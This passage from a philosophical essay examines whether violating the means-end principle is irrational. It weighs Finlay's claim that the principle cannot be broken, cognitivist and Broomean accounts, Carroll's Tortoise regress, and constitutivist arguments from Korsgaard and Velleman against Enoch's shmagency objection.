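Finlay thinks IN(4) fails his other test because nobody can violate it. He keeps Kant's claim that whoever wills the end wills the means, but drops the qualification about reason.

An intention is always an intention to act in some way, so to intend an end is to intend to act so as to bring it about. To intend the necessary means to that end is to intend the same thing. These are two descriptions of a single intention, so nobody can intend the end without intending the necessary means.

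It does not yet follow that anyone intends a particular action. Suppose a man wants to spot the kitten on a dark floor so that he won't step on it, and believes he must turn on the light. He also believes that turning on the light will startle the fish. He takes turning on the light and startling the fish to be the same action, but he intends only to turn on the light. In general, a person who intends one thing need not intend everything he believes to be identical with it. So the man could apparently intend the necessary means, believe that turning on the light is the necessary means, and still not intend to turn on the light.

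To close this gap, Finlay describes an intention as a disposition to keep track of a goal in one's thinking as circumstances change. If the switch is broken, the man will look for another way to light the room, but he won't look for another way to startle the fish if it sleeps through it all. In believing that turning on the light is the necessary means, he identifies the feature of his action that he thinks will help him see the kitten, which startling the fish won't do. While he believes this, he has to keep track of turning on the light in trying to take the necessary means. Because keeping track of a goal in this way is intending it, he intends to turn on the light.

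If this argument works, IN(4) is a law of logic, not a norm. It seems impossible to object to because it is impossible to break. According to Finlay, Kantians have overlooked this because "willing an end" is vague. In one sense, people can't will the end without willing the means. In other senses they can, but then the demand to will the means is no longer obviously reasonable.

The first half of the argument is fairly persuasive. If a woman says that she intends to reach the summit but does not intend to do whatever it takes, she probably only wishes she were there. The last step is less secure, because a disposition need not operate every time. A driver who is disposed to check his mirrors before pulling out may still pull out once without checking. If an intention is a disposition to keep track of what the end requires, someone with the intention will usually come to intend the necessary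 means, but may sometimes fail to. The principle would then be constitutive, as Worsnip proposes, but not logical.

Finlay allows for some lapses. People have many intentions they are not thinking about, and rage or panic can make them overlook one. He suggests that such a lapse is a failure of memory, or that the person did not really intend the end at that moment. The second suggestion is awkward, since it seems to imply that people have no intentions while they are asleep.

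### The smoker and the rider

Suppose a smoker has resolved to quit and then lights a cigarette. This does not violate IN(4), because he could smoke this one and quit tomorrow. Finlay thinks addiction is so hard to escape partly because the smoker knows that one more cigarette is compatible with quitting.

For a real test, the smoker must resolve never to smoke again after midnight, and then light up at ten past, knowing that this breaks his resolution. Finlay cannot imagine that the man still intends never to smoke after midnight. It is easy to imagine instead that he has made a new resolution that this cigarette will be his last, that he has given up hope of quitting, or that he is deceiving himself, perhaps with the thought that it isn't midnight yet in California. He may still wish never to smoke again, but that is different from intending not to.

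The other standard example comes from Korsgaard's *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (1997). As Finlay recounts it, a woman is determined to overcome her fear of riding roller coasters, but when it is time to ride, she walks away in terror. Korsgaard offers her as someone who wills an end and fails to take the means. Finlay thinks the woman is no longer resolved to ride by the time she turns away.

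Joseph Raz thought that feelings could help settle such cases, because a person who has given up an end should feel no conflict, guilt or remorse about neglecting it. Finlay replies that people can feel all of these about ends that they merely desire, or think they should have adopted. He seems right, so the smoker's guilt does not show that he still intends to quit. What people do before and after is probably better evidence. If the rider rejoins the queue ten minutes later without reconsidering, it is natural to say that she intended to ride all along and that panic stopped her. Finlay can say instead that her intention lapsed and came back, but he needs a reason to prefer that description.

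Finlay's main reason is that intending to do something now is trying to do it now. The rider is not trying to board as she walks away, so she can't intend to. But this conclusion depends on his account of intention, so the example can't support that account. A fairer test would involve a means that is due now and an end that comes later. Suppose the smoker believes that he can quit only with the help of a clinic that opens in March, and that he must post a form today to get a place. He doesn't post it. Because the intention in question is to quit in March, his inaction today does not by itself imply that he lacks it. To show that he does, Finlay would have to rely on his claim about keeping track of goals, which is the weakest part of his argument.

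The nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick described people who act against a resolution out of passion or habit without consciously cancelling it. Finlay answers that an old resolution does not bind us merely because we never took it back. If as a child he resolved never to make his own children eat vegetables, he is not irrational when he insists that his daughter eat hers. This is a good answer about childhood resolutions, but it is less convincing for the smoker, who made his resolution the same evening. Korsgaard would add that someone who always gave in to fear or temptation would have no will at all. Even if that is true, it does not show what the rider intended on this one occasion.

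Finlay holds that people ordinarily call someone irrational for acting on a passing urge against their stable desires, as when a footballer in a rage commits a foul that makes his team lose a match he badly wants to win. The smoker can be irrational in this sense without violating IN(4).

In a note, Finlay also concedes that it may be irrational to take a worse means over a better one without good reason, and that his opponents could use this to escape his argument. He says that with more space he would argue that such a choice is impossible too. The minimiser is a problem for him here. If drugs A and B are the only treatments, the necessary means to a cure is to take A or B, and she takes B, which is less likely to work. If she really intends to recover, she still complies with IN(4), so IN(4) does not rule her out even if it is a law of logic.

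### Refusal as a conflict of beliefs

Other philosophers accept that people sometimes fail to intend the means, and look for the fault in their beliefs. Cognitivism about practical reason is the view that intentions must be coherent because the beliefs they involve must be. Gilbert Harman, David Velleman, Kieran Setiya and Wallace (2001, *Normativity, Commitment, and Instrumental Reason*) have defended versions of it. The view is attractive because hardly anyone doubts that beliefs should be consistent, but it is harder to say why intentions should be.

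Brunero, in *Cognitivism about Practical Rationality* (2014), sets out a simple derivation. A man intends to travel to New York this afternoon but does not intend to buy a plane ticket. Assume that intending to do something involves believing that one will do it. Then he believes:

(1) I will travel to New York this afternoon.

He also has a belief about the means:

(2) I will travel to New York this afternoon only if I intend to buy a ticket.

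From these it follows that:

(3) I intend to buy a ticket.

Rationality requires him to believe what plainly follows from his beliefs or to revise them. If he has no opinion about (3), his beliefs are incomplete, and if he believes (3) is false, they are inconsistent. He can fix this by giving up (1), and with it his intention to travel, by giving up (2), or by coming to believe (3). These match the ways of satisfying the means-end principle, provided that he comes to believe (3) by forming the intention to take the means.

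The assumption that people believe they will do whatever they intend is doubtful. A man may intend to lift a heavy log off his porch without any view about whether he will succeed. Michael Bratman described an absent-minded cyclist who intends to stop at a bookshop on the way home. The cyclist doesn't believe that he will stop, because he knows he tends to go on autopilot once he is on his bike.

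Harman suggested that such people intend only to *try*. Brunero argues that this reply preserves the assumption but makes the derivation fail. Suppose the man believes that he will lift the log only if he intends to bend his knees, and does not intend to bend them. He is clearly incoherent. But he can *try* to lift the log without bending his knees, as he did last time, when he failed. If he intends only to try, he is not neglecting any necessary means, and the cognitivist can't explain what is wrong with him. Velleman distinguished plans, which involve believing that one will succeed, from goals, which don't. This doesn't help either, since the man is just as incoherent if lifting the log is only a goal.

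Velleman defended the assumption by asking why an agent's intentions must be consistent if he can be agnostic about whether he will carry them out. In reply, Brunero describes a shopper at a farmers' market. Farmer Joe grows five kinds of fruit and each day brings four of them, picked at random. For each fruit, the shopper can therefore have credence 0.8 that she will be able to buy it. Suppose, as Robert Audi proposed, that intending to buy a fruit requires only believing that one is more likely than not to buy it. Then she can intend to buy each of the five. If she has all five intentions while knowing that Joe will bring only four fruits, she is irrational, but her credences are coherent. On Audi's account, then, an agent can have coherent beliefs and incoherent intentions, although this shopper has conflicting ends rather than an end whose means she refuses.

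Wallace makes a weaker assumption, that a person who intends to do something must believe it *possible*. Someone who believes that global warming can't stop immediately can still want it to, but she can't intend to stop it immediately. If the traveller knows what he does and doesn't intend, he would then hold three beliefs that are jointly inconsistent: that the trip is possible, that it is possible only if he intends to buy a ticket, and that he does not intend to buy one.

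But Brunero doubts that the traveller believes quite this. The traveller thinks that he can't travel *without* intending to buy a ticket, but he still thinks the trip is possible, since he could decide to buy one. These beliefs are consistent with believing that he has no such intention. Similarly, even if Hank is not going to Tennessee, it may be possible for him to go to Nashville and impossible for him to go there without going to Tennessee.

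Brunero then builds a better version for the cognitivists. It assumes only that nobody intends to do what he believes he certainly will not do. The traveller believes that he does not intend to buy a ticket, and that if he does not intend to buy one, he certainly will not go. It follows that he certainly will not go. If he draws this conclusion, he no longer intends to go, so he is no longer incoherent. If he still intends to go, he has failed to believe something that plainly follows from his other beliefs.

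This version applies directly to an agent who deliberately refuses the means. She knows that she does not intend the means and that she will certainly fail unless she does. If her beliefs are coherent, she is certain that she will fail. So she can still intend the end only if someone can intend to do what they are certain they will not do.

Elizabeth Anscombe, an English philosopher, thought that a person can intend to do something while being certain that she will not do it. A man hanging from a ledge may intend to hold on while being as certain as possible that he will fall, and a prisoner may intend not to break under torture while being equally certain that he will. St Peter intended not to deny Christ, although Christ had prophesied that he would. Brunero replies that the man on the ledge may intend only to hold on for as long as he can, which the man does not think impossible. Brunero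 also argues that an intention normally settles what to do and guides further planning, and that it is hard to see how it could do either if the agent is certain that no plan will work. Peter's case is harder to explain this way, because he intended never to deny Christ, but perhaps he did not believe the prophecy. Even if Anscombe's examples succeed, the people in them are all doing their best, so the examples do not show that a person could go on intending an end that she is certain to miss only because she refuses to pursue it.

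### People who are wrong about their own intentions

Cognitivism has more trouble with people who misjudge their own intentions. Bratman pressed this objection, and Wallace states a version of it himself. Suppose the traveller wrongly believes he intends to buy a ticket, perhaps because he remembers deciding to buy one for an earlier trip. He believes that he will go, that he will go only if he intends to buy a ticket, and that he intends to buy one. These beliefs are consistent, and no relevant belief is missing. Yet he intends the end, believes that it requires intending the means, and does not intend the means.

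Brunero (2005), in *Two Approaches to Instrumental Rationality and Belief Consistency*, gives a related example. Alice intends to pass a test and knows that she must study, but she forgets about studying, so she neither intends to study nor notices that she lacks the intention. Wallace's account doesn't imply that she is irrational, because she does not believe that she lacks the intention. The simpler derivation does imply this, since she fails to believe something that follows from her other beliefs. It does not imply that the traveller is irrational, because the traveller has the corresponding belief, although it is false.

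According to Brunero, Wallace replied that people's intentions ordinarily match their beliefs about what they intend. That is probably true, but one exception is enough to show that having coherent beliefs is not the same as having coherent intentions. Brunero also thinks the reply gets the order wrong. A belief about what one intends is meant to be accurate, so a man who realises he has not decided to buy a ticket has to decide to buy one before he has any ground for believing that he has decided. His reason for deciding therefore can't be that it would make his beliefs consistent.

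Setiya tried to show that the traveller's false belief about his own intentions is itself irrational. But a false belief about one's own mind can fit with everything else one believes.

In his later paper, Brunero suggests that cognitivists would do best to accept that the traveller is not irrational. We already excuse people who don't know what their ends require. We would also excuse the doctoral student who does not yet intend to submit her final paperwork, even if she wrongly trusts that she will form the intention in time. If a false belief about her future intentions excuses her, the traveller's false belief about his present intentions might excuse him too.

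This may be a good reason not to blame the traveller, but it does not make his intentions coherent. He has the end and believes that the means is necessary, but he doesn't intend to take it. A man who doesn't know he needs a ticket is not means-end incoherent, because he lacks the belief about the means. Nor is the student, because she doesn't believe that she needs the intention now.

But he has not *refused* anything. If his wife asked whether he had bought the ticket, he would realize his mistake and buy it. So Bratman's objection shows that someone with coherent beliefs can still have incoherent intentions, but not that they could knowingly reject the means to an end.

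### A fault in the intentions

Even if everyone who knowingly refuses the means has incoherent beliefs, that may not be what is wrong with them. Brunero asks how the traveller should revise his beliefs if he realises that he does not intend to buy a ticket. Someone whose beliefs conflict should revise whichever his evidence supports least. The traveller has very good evidence from introspection that he lacks the intention, and no evidence that he has it. If he is also sure that he needs a ticket, he should conclude that he certainly will not go. Cognitivism therefore implies that people who notice that they do not intend the means should almost always give up the end. But a man who notices that he has not decided to buy a ticket need not conclude that he won't go. He can decide to buy one, and if anything, most people would expect him to.

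A cognitivist might answer that evidence about one's own intentions differs from evidence about the weather, since one can change one's intentions. But the traveller should change his only if the trip is worth the fare, and he cannot determine whether it is by making his beliefs consistent.

Brunero also complains that cognitivism explains very little of practical rationality. It does not explain why it is irrational to believe one ought to do something without intending to do it. Nor does it cover means that are not necessary, so it does not apply to the minimiser. This objection is weaker, because different kinds of irrationality may have different explanations.

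John Broome located the fault in the intentions themselves. Believing something means taking it to be true, and intending something means being set to *make* it true. Suppose Chris intends to buy a boat and believes that he must borrow money to do so. If he will buy a boat, and buying one requires borrowing, it follows that he will borrow. Someone who believes the first two things ought to believe the third. Chris is set to make the first true, so on Broome's account he ought to be set to make the third true as well. The same logical relation applies to beliefs and to intentions, but the demand on intentions doesn't come from the one on beliefs. Brunero counts it as an advantage of this account that Chris can't satisfy the demand merely by being mistaken about what he intends.

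Wallace objects that this account seems to require too many intentions. To get to his eleven o'clock class, he must drive off before half past ten, and he must also crush the acorns on the street. It would be odd to say that he ought to intend to crush them. Broome replies that we need to intend only necessary means, not necessary side effects, but logic alone does not distinguish the two. The strict definition of means-end incoherence avoids the problem, since Wallace does not believe that he must *intend* to crush the acorns. That makes the definition more accurate but does not explain why the incoherence is a fault. In *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, Sylvan also accepts that practical rationality includes structural demands that do not reduce to demands on belief, but he argues that we can do without instrumental rationality.

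If neither Finlay nor the cognitivists are right, an agent can have coherent beliefs and incoherent intentions. The mistaken traveller is a believable example, because he does not know what he is doing. Someone who knew would be much stranger, because she would have to intend to succeed while being certain that her own refusal would make her fail. To believe this of her, we would need some sign of the intention other than her taking the means or expecting success. If she kept planning her first evening in New York, turned down a dinner at home, and was troubled when a friend pointed out that she had no ticket, we might believe, at least for a while, that she still intended to go. But if she agreed that she had no ticket, would not buy one, and felt no pressure to change her mind about anything, we would have little reason to think that she intended to go. The same doubt applies to Broome's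 man who sits singing in the window of a burning hotel. We know that he intends to live only because Broome tells us so, and his behaviour suggests that he no longer does.

### How often the conditions hold

None of these philosophers counts how often people are means-end incoherent in the strict sense, but the conditions suggest that it is uncommon and usually brief. Suppose a traveller intends to go to New York, the last flight leaves at three, and the airline stops selling tickets at two. If he hasn't decided to buy a ticket at nine in the morning, he is not incoherent, because he can put off the decision. If he could also take a train, he doesn't need a plane ticket. He meets the conditions only if he believes that there is no train, that it is nearly two, and that he must decide now, and still intends to go without intending to buy the ticket. After two he will believe that he can't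 go and will probably stop intending to, so the whole episode might last five minutes.

Most people who neglect their ends never reach this point. Someone who is putting off a diet, a savings plan or a novel can always start tomorrow, like the smoker who has not fixed a date, so he may make no progress for thirty years without violating the means-end principle.

If we count a choice among several means as itself a necessary means, as Finlay does, the conditions hold much more often, and the principle applies to nearly everyone who has an end. From nine o'clock, the traveller believes that he must either take the train or buy a plane ticket before two, and he violates the principle unless he intends to do one or the other. This is a weak requirement, because few people would say that he intended to go to New York if he did not intend to get there in any of the ways he thought possible. Finlay's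 claim that nobody can violate the principle is most plausible when the principle is read this way. It is least plausible at five to two, when the traveller has only one means left and may still intend to go even though he has not decided on it.

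## Arguing with an agent who rejects the means-end principle

A traveller with five minutes left to buy a ticket usually just needs reminding. But suppose he agrees with his wife that he intends to go to New York, that he can't get there without a ticket, and that he must decide now. He even agrees that anyone in his position ought to decide to buy one, but he goes back to his newspaper instead. He hasn't missed any fact that she could point out, and it is hard to see what else she could tell him.

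Some philosophers conclude from cases like this that the means-end principle is more basic than any reason we could give for following it. Others conclude only that argument alone cannot make people act. Both sides draw on Lewis Carroll's "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles", a short comic dialogue about geometry.

### Carroll's Tortoise

Lewis Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, published in *Mind* in 1895, is a dialogue in which Achilles tries to make the Tortoise accept the conclusion of a valid argument. According to Abeles and Moktefi's (2017) introduction to the dialogue, logicians had immediately answered a paradox that Carroll published the year before, but nobody answered this one in his lifetime. Philosophers of logic now treat it as a classic.

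The argument comes from the first proposition of Euclid:

(A) If two things are equal to a third, they are equal to each other.

(B) Two sides of this triangle are both equal to a third length.

(Z) Those two sides are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but does not yet accept that Z must be true if they are. It challenges Achilles to force it, by logic, to accept Z.

Achilles begins by asking it to accept another statement:

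(C) If A and B are true, Z must be true.

The Tortoise agrees at once, provided that Achilles writes C down in his notebook. Achilles does, and tells the Tortoise that it must now accept Z. But the Tortoise points out that someone could accept all three premises without seeing that Z follows from them.

So Achilles tries again:

(D) If A, B and C are true, Z must be true.

The Tortoise accepts D too, then asks what would happen if it still refused to accept Z. Achilles replies, "Then Logic would take you by the throat," and says the Tortoise would have no choice. The Tortoise asks him to write that down too, as E: if A, B, C and D are true, Z must be true. When the narrator passes by some months later, Achilles and the Tortoise have reached step 1,001 and have several million to go.

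Achilles never makes his argument stronger, because A and B already entail Z, and C is only the claim that they do. To get from A and B to Z, the Tortoise has to draw the conclusion. If Achilles adds a description of that step as a premise, the Tortoise still has to draw the conclusion from the longer list.

Achilles also assumes that anyone who accepts A and B is bound to accept Z. Gilbert Harman pointed out that this is not a rule of logic. If the Tortoise had measured the two sides and found one longer than the other, it might do better to give up A or B. C is a claim about which statements can be true together, so the Tortoise could accept it and still wonder which of them to believe. The wide-scope means-end principle leaves an agent a similar choice, since she can give up the end. But the Tortoise doesn't give up any of its premises, so Harman's point does not excuse its refusal to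 accept Z.

### A practical Tortoise

James Dreier presented a practical version of the dialogue in *Humean Doubts about the Practical Justification of Morality* (1997). Under his means-end rule, as quoted in Jollimore's *Why Is Instrumental Rationality Rational* (2005), if you desire to do one thing and believe that you will do it by doing another, you ought to do the other. This rule is looser than the means-end principle, but Dreier's argument works the same way for either.

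Suppose Ann has a toothache. She wants it to stop, believes that the tablet in front of her would stop it, and has nothing against tablets. Yet she is not at all moved to take the tablet. We can't help her by describing the pain more vividly or explaining how the tablet works, because she already knows both.

Someone who thinks that all reasons depend on desires will look for a desire that Ann lacks. The obvious candidate is a desire to take the means to her ends. Suppose she acquires it. She now wants to relieve her toothache and to be someone who takes the means to her ends, and she sees that taking the tablet would achieve both. But the new desire has only given her another end, with the tablet as a means to it. Ann still doesn't take the tablet, because wanting an end and knowing the means doesn't move her.

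We could then give her a desire to take the means to the end of being someone who takes the means to her ends. She sees that taking the tablet would satisfy this desire too, and again she doesn't take it. Each added desire would have moved someone who already takes the means to her ends, but that person would have taken the tablet without it.

We might try giving Ann a desire to swallow the tablet for its own sake. Perhaps she would then swallow it without thinking about means and ends, as people scratch an itch. But she would have swallowed a chalk tablet just as readily, so her toothache would stop only by luck. The next time she wanted something, she would be no better at getting it.

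The new desire could instead directly cause Ann to take the means whenever she has an end. That would cure her, but the desire would not be of the same kind as her desire for relief, because it would not move her by giving her something to achieve. It would be the disposition that other people have and she lacked. Wallace mentions philosophers who explain how people can act on their grasp of their reasons by adding to their ordinary desires a desire to do what one ought. That desire can also be understood in either of these ways. If it is one more end, Ann could have it, believe that she ought to take the tablet, and still not take it. If it is what turns her beliefs about what she ought to do into action, it is misleading to call it a desire.

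Dreier concluded that the authority of the means-end rule cannot depend on a desire, because a desire gives a person a reason to act only if the rule already governs her. Even a follower of Hume therefore has to accept one practical requirement that holds whatever people want. As Jollimore notes, Ann only has to be motivated to act as the rule requires, and she can be so motivated without acknowledging the rule or even having thought of it.

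Dreier did not think moral requirements have the same status. A man who doesn't care about morality can still ask what he would gain by being honest, and act on the answer. If we gave him a desire to be good, he would look for ways to be good. Ann can't use any answer of that kind. Dreier therefore thought someone could doubt whether there is reason to be moral without doubting whether there is reason to take the means to one's ends.

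Peter Railton and Simon Blackburn also used Carroll's dialogue. Railton, in a paper in the same volume as Dreier's, compared reasoning about what to believe with reasoning about what to do. He argued that neither can be entirely hypothetical. At some point, a person's beliefs and desires have to move her without a further belief or desire that they should. Blackburn, in *Practical Tortoise Raising* (1995), drew a conclusion closer to Hume's. He argued that whatever facts and principles a person accepts, whether they move her is a further matter that depends on something facts and reason do not control.

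All three could say, in nearly the same words, that Ann lacks something that is neither a belief nor another thing to want. Dreier thinks it is a requirement of reason, while Blackburn thinks it belongs with the passions. The toothache story fits both views equally well, so if Ann is irrational, something other than the regress has to show it.

### What the regress proves

Writing on Carroll's regress, Brunero (2005) argued against both Railton and Dreier and drew a more modest conclusion. He thinks that being instrumentally rational involves a higher-order commitment to combine willing an end with taking the necessary means. This commitment cannot be part of either thing it combines, just as an instruction to mix flour and water is not a third ingredient. Suppose we add the commitment to Ann's end, so that she now wills relief from toothache together with taking the means to whatever she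 wills. Her end is more complicated, but she still has to combine willing it with taking the means.

Brunero says that this account does not support instrumentalism, the view that practical rationality consists entirely of instrumental rationality. This is because other principles also require people to combine attitudes. Suppose a woman believes that she ought to apologise to her brother but does not intend to. If we persuade her that people ought to do what they believe they ought to do, she gains another belief about what she ought to do but still doesn't intend to apologise.

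Dreier could answer that a desire would help her. If she wanted to do whatever she believed she ought to do, and took the means to her ends, she would apologise. So the requirement she breaks can depend on a desire, while his means-end rule cannot. This difference is real, but it shows less than it seems to, because a *belief* might help Ann. Suppose she always intends to do what she believes she ought to do, and we persuade her that she ought to take the means to her ends. She would then conclude that she ought to take the tablet, and would do so. So someone with no direct disposition to take the means to her ends could still take them through another disposition. An agent needs some way of getting from attitudes to action that is not itself another attitude, but Carroll's regress does not show that it has to be the means-end principle. Korsgaard goes further and argues that the instrumental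 principle cannot stand alone, because if no principles direct us to adopt certain ends, there can be no requirement to take the means to them.

Perhaps the regress starts only because Achilles puts his rules in the wrong form. In *Rules and Self-Citation*, Simchen discusses a neglected solution in which the rule that licenses the inference cites itself. The Tortoise keeps asking Achilles to write down the rule he has just relied on, but a rule that cited itself would already be on the list. According to Simchen, the sceptic's strongest reply is that people can accept a rule either as a guide to action or merely as a truth. The Tortoise could accept even a self-citing rule as an interesting truth about triangles and inferences, and Ann could do the same with a rule about tablets. Simchen finds this reply unsatisfactory. He proposes that we think of rules as representations of behaviour that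 people use for both theoretical and practical purposes, and he argues that the sceptical problem then never arises. Still, the distinction describes Ann well, because she accepts the means-end principle as a truth but not as a guide to action.

In *What Carroll's Tortoise Actually Proves* (2013), a follow-up to Brunero's paper, Jan Willem Wieland rejected two existing accounts of what such arguments prove and defended a third. The lack of agreement is understandable, because two conclusions are easy to confuse. The argument about Ann strongly supports the conclusion that the means-end principle cannot work as one more premise or desire, but it does not establish that anyone who rejects the principle is irrational.

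Dreier's argument about Ann also applies to the minimiser, who wants to recover from her illness but always takes the drug less likely to cure her. We can't make her follow the means-end rule by giving her a desire to follow it. Suppose she also wanted to take effective means to her ends. Drug A, the more effective drug, would then satisfy two of her desires, which would make it an even better option than before. Because she minimises, she would still take drug B.

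But the same argument applies to the minimisers' rule. Suppose a group of minimisers tries to convert an ordinary patient by giving her a strong desire to choose badly. She may well take drug B, but she takes it because it effectively satisfies her new desire. She is still taking good means to her ends, though one of those ends is now peculiar. To become a minimiser, she would have to be bad at satisfying that desire too. So the minimisers' rule, like the ordinary rule, doesn't depend on a desire. Nobody thinks this independence makes the minimisers' rule a requirement of reason, so it can't be what makes the ordinary rule one.

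Pointing out that Ann and the minimiser cannot be persuaded does not help either. Jollimore holds that a person who refuses to accept what is well supported by scientific evidence may be unreasonable without being irrational, unless we define "scientific evidence" so broadly that the refusal becomes a contradiction. He adds that we might regard someone who refuses to accept moral reasons the same way. A critic of Ann needs to explain why her refusal is irrational and not just unreasonable. Dreier's best answer is probably that a person who is never moved to take the means to a thing does not really desire it. But he would then be relying on a claim about what it takes to have a desire, or to be an agent, instead of on the regress.

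### What it takes to be an agent

Korsgaard makes a claim of this kind about willing. As Finlay reports it, her argument begins by distinguishing willing an end from merely having a desire that pushes one towards it. A woman who wills to finish a novel commits herself to working on it at other times too, including mornings when she would rather stay in bed. Korsgaard concludes that willing is general, like laying down a law for oneself.

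Now suppose that difficulty, dread or boredom stops this woman every time. On Monday her desire to write is stronger, and she sits down at her desk. On Tuesday her desire to stay in bed is stronger, and on Wednesday she sees a friend. She never does anything beyond what her desires make her do. Korsgaard concludes that there is no difference between her will and the desires operating in her, and therefore that she does not exist as an agent.

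If this is right, we have misdescribed anyone who claims to reject the means-end principle altogether. He says he has ends and is free to neglect them, but if he never follows through on an end, he has never willed one. In that case, there is no agent whom we could judge to be irrational or not.

Korsgaard supports this with an account of how a person comes to see her actions as her own. To regard her writing as something *she* does, and not as a result of whichever impulse is strongest, the novelist has to think of herself as more than her state of mind at the moment. Nobody observes such a self directly, so she can only infer it as the cause of her actions. We recognise causes by regular connections, so she has to act on constant principles to find a lasting agent behind what she does.

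Finlay objects that even if Korsgaard's account is right, it shows only that a person without constant principles could not *recognise* that she exists as an agent, not that she doesn't exist as one. Finlay draws the harsher conclusion that Korsgaard's lasting self is a fiction, and that her principles require people to act so that they appear to have one.

Another difficulty is that the means-end principle is only one of many constant principles an agent could act on. The minimiser takes the worse drug every time, whatever her mood, so she is not at the mercy of her impulses. An observer could attribute her actions to a single lasting cause as easily as anyone else's. If acting on a constant principle makes someone an agent, she is one, even though she does not pursue her ends effectively. Korsgaard could reply that the minimiser's real end must be to stay ill, but that reply is less convincing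 about one odd patient than about people in general.

David Velleman also thinks that action has a constitutive aim, one that something must have to count as an action, but he thinks the aim is self-understanding. He compares this to the way belief aims at truth. In one of his examples, someone walking up Fifth Avenue suddenly realises that he doesn't know what he is doing there, and he stops until he remembers. Velleman thinks people are always trying to do what makes sense to them, given what they know about themselves.

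The aim of understanding oneself usually favours taking the means to one's ends. If Ann wants the pain to stop but leaves the tablet on the table, her behaviour will probably puzzle her. But if she has behaved like this for years, she might think "That's just what I'm like" and be more surprised if she took the tablet. Velleman can answer that, because she wants relief and knows how to get it, swallowing the tablet would still be easier to understand than leaving it. This is obviously true for most people, but for Ann it depends on how much of her self-knowledge comes from her desires and how much from her past behaviour. So even if all agents aim to understand themselves, it takes a further argument to show that they must all follow the means-end principle.

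### Shmagents

The best-known objection to arguments like Korsgaard's and Velleman's comes from David Enoch's *Agency, Shmagency* (2006). Enoch asks why anyone should care about being an agent, even if everything Korsgaard and Velleman claim about agency is true. Suppose an agent must aim at unifying itself, or at understanding itself, or at whatever the correct theory says. Someone might reply that he is content to be a *shmagent*, who is very like an agent but lacks the constitutive aim, and who does things that are very like actions but are not actions.

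Chess helps illustrate Enoch's argument. Suppose that playing chess partly consists in trying to checkmate one's opponent. Then a woman who moves the pieces according to the rules but only wants to make pretty patterns isn't playing chess. If we tell her this, she may agree and go on making patterns. We haven't given her a reason to try for checkmate unless she has a reason to play chess. Similarly, Enoch thinks, showing that an agent must follow some principle doesn't show that anyone has a reason to follow it. We also need a reason to be an agent, and what agency consists in doesn't supply one.

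Ann could make the same reply to Korsgaard. If told that she has never willed an end, she might say that what she has instead suits her well enough. She hopes the pain will stop, imagines how pleasant that will be, and is glad on the days when it does. She doesn't mind if philosophers say that only people who get up and take tablets have an "end". Few of us would want her life, but that doesn't show that she has made a mistake in reasoning.

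Korsgaard claims that an agent who never wills an end does not exist. Finlay also asks why a person couldn't reasonably choose not to exist in this sense. Existentialists and Buddhists have long taught that the self is a myth and that people are better off without it. If Korsgaard answers that we want to exist as agents, she makes the principle's authority depend on a desire, which she set out to avoid. If she answers that reason commands us to exist as agents, she has to defend a command that is much less obvious than the one she was trying to explain.

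The usual answer, which Luca Ferrero developed in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency* (2009), is that agency differs from chess because nobody can step outside it. A chess player can get up from the board and ask whether chess is worth her time. She is then no longer playing, but she is still an agent, and she can weigh chess against tennis or going to bed early. Agency has no comparable alternatives, since playing tennis and going to bed are also things people do as agents. Asking whether one has reason to be an agent is itself practical reflection, so anyone who asks is exercising agency. People can end their agency, for instance by killing themselves, but they still exercise it in deciding to do so.

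Velleman gives a similar answer in *How We Get Along* (2009). He thinks what counts as a reason for acting depends on the constitutive aim of action. Someone who asks whether to pursue that aim is already pursuing it if they ask from inside agency. If they ask from outside, they have given up the only standard by which an answer could be right or wrong, so it is unclear what they are asking for.

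This reply is strong against a man who announces that he has decided to become a shmagent to save himself trouble, since he has chosen a means to an end. It is less effective against Ann, who never announces or decides anything.

Enoch replied in *Shmagency Revisited* (2011) that the objection doesn't need a shmagent to make it. An ordinary agent can ask whether the nature of agency explains why its principles have authority over her, and she can notice that an explanation is missing without stepping outside agency. Even if only agents can ask the question, that doesn't make any particular answer a good one. A sceptic who relies on the means-end principle throughout his argument may also be using it only to show that his opponents' assumptions lead to problems, without accepting it himself.

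Enoch also denied that being unable to leave an activity gives anyone a reason to succeed at it. Suppose a prisoner's guards make him play chess every afternoon for the rest of his life. Perhaps he can't play without making some attempt to win, but he could still play half-heartedly and ask why it matters who wins. Ferrero can reply that the prisoner is able to ask this because he has a life apart from the game and can compare the game with the other things he cares about. An agent has no life apart from agency from which to make such a comparison. This difference is real, and it may mean that no one can be indifferent to agency in the way that the prisoner is indifferent to chess. But Enoch wants to know whether the principles of agency have authority, and people can be unable to doubt a principle even if it has no authority.

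If Ferrero and Velleman's argument succeeds, it shows that no agent rejects the means-end principle wholesale, but not that a wholesale rejecter is irrational. If Ann never takes the means to anything, then on their view she is not enough of an agent to be criticised as irrational. The argument also doesn't show anything wrong with a philosopher who denies that the principle has authority but takes a tablet whenever her tooth aches, because she does everything they think an agent must.

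### Occasional violation and wholesale rejection

Korsgaard agrees that a rule that nobody could break would not be a norm. She therefore has to allow that an agent can sometimes break the means-end principle, like the woman who resolves to ride a roller coaster but walks away in terror. She argues that nobody could break it all the time. But if only constant violation would destroy someone's agency, it is unclear what is wrong with a single violation.

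Finlay argues this point by analogy with the advice to brush one's teeth. People who never brush will lose their teeth, but it does not follow that anyone must brush tonight. Likewise, if an agent ceases to exist only when she never or seldom takes the means to her ends, she can reasonably ignore the principle on many occasions. The roller-coaster rider could walk away, keep most of her other resolutions and remain just as much of an agent.

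Korsgaard answers that a person must unify herself even on a single occasion, because to see herself as active *now*, she must already think of herself as acting on other possible occasions. This doesn't depend on her having a reason to want to last into the future. Finlay replies that Korsgaard's view may mean someone who doesn't take the means to her ends isn't acting. In that case nobody can act and break the means-end principle, even once, so by Korsgaard's own standard it is not a norm. If Korsgaard means something weaker, Finlay thinks she still hasn't explained why we ought to follow the principle.

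She also has a way to describe a violation while it happens. On her view, a person has a part that wills and a part, made up of desires and impulses, that can resist. She breaks the principle when her mind is set on the end but her impulses carry her away from the means. Finlay objects that acting on a desire is voluntary, unlike blinking or jerking a knee, so the desire can't be something outside the active will. This seems right about the rider. She was terrified, but she left the queue by turning round and walking, and she could probably have stopped to hold a gate open for someone.

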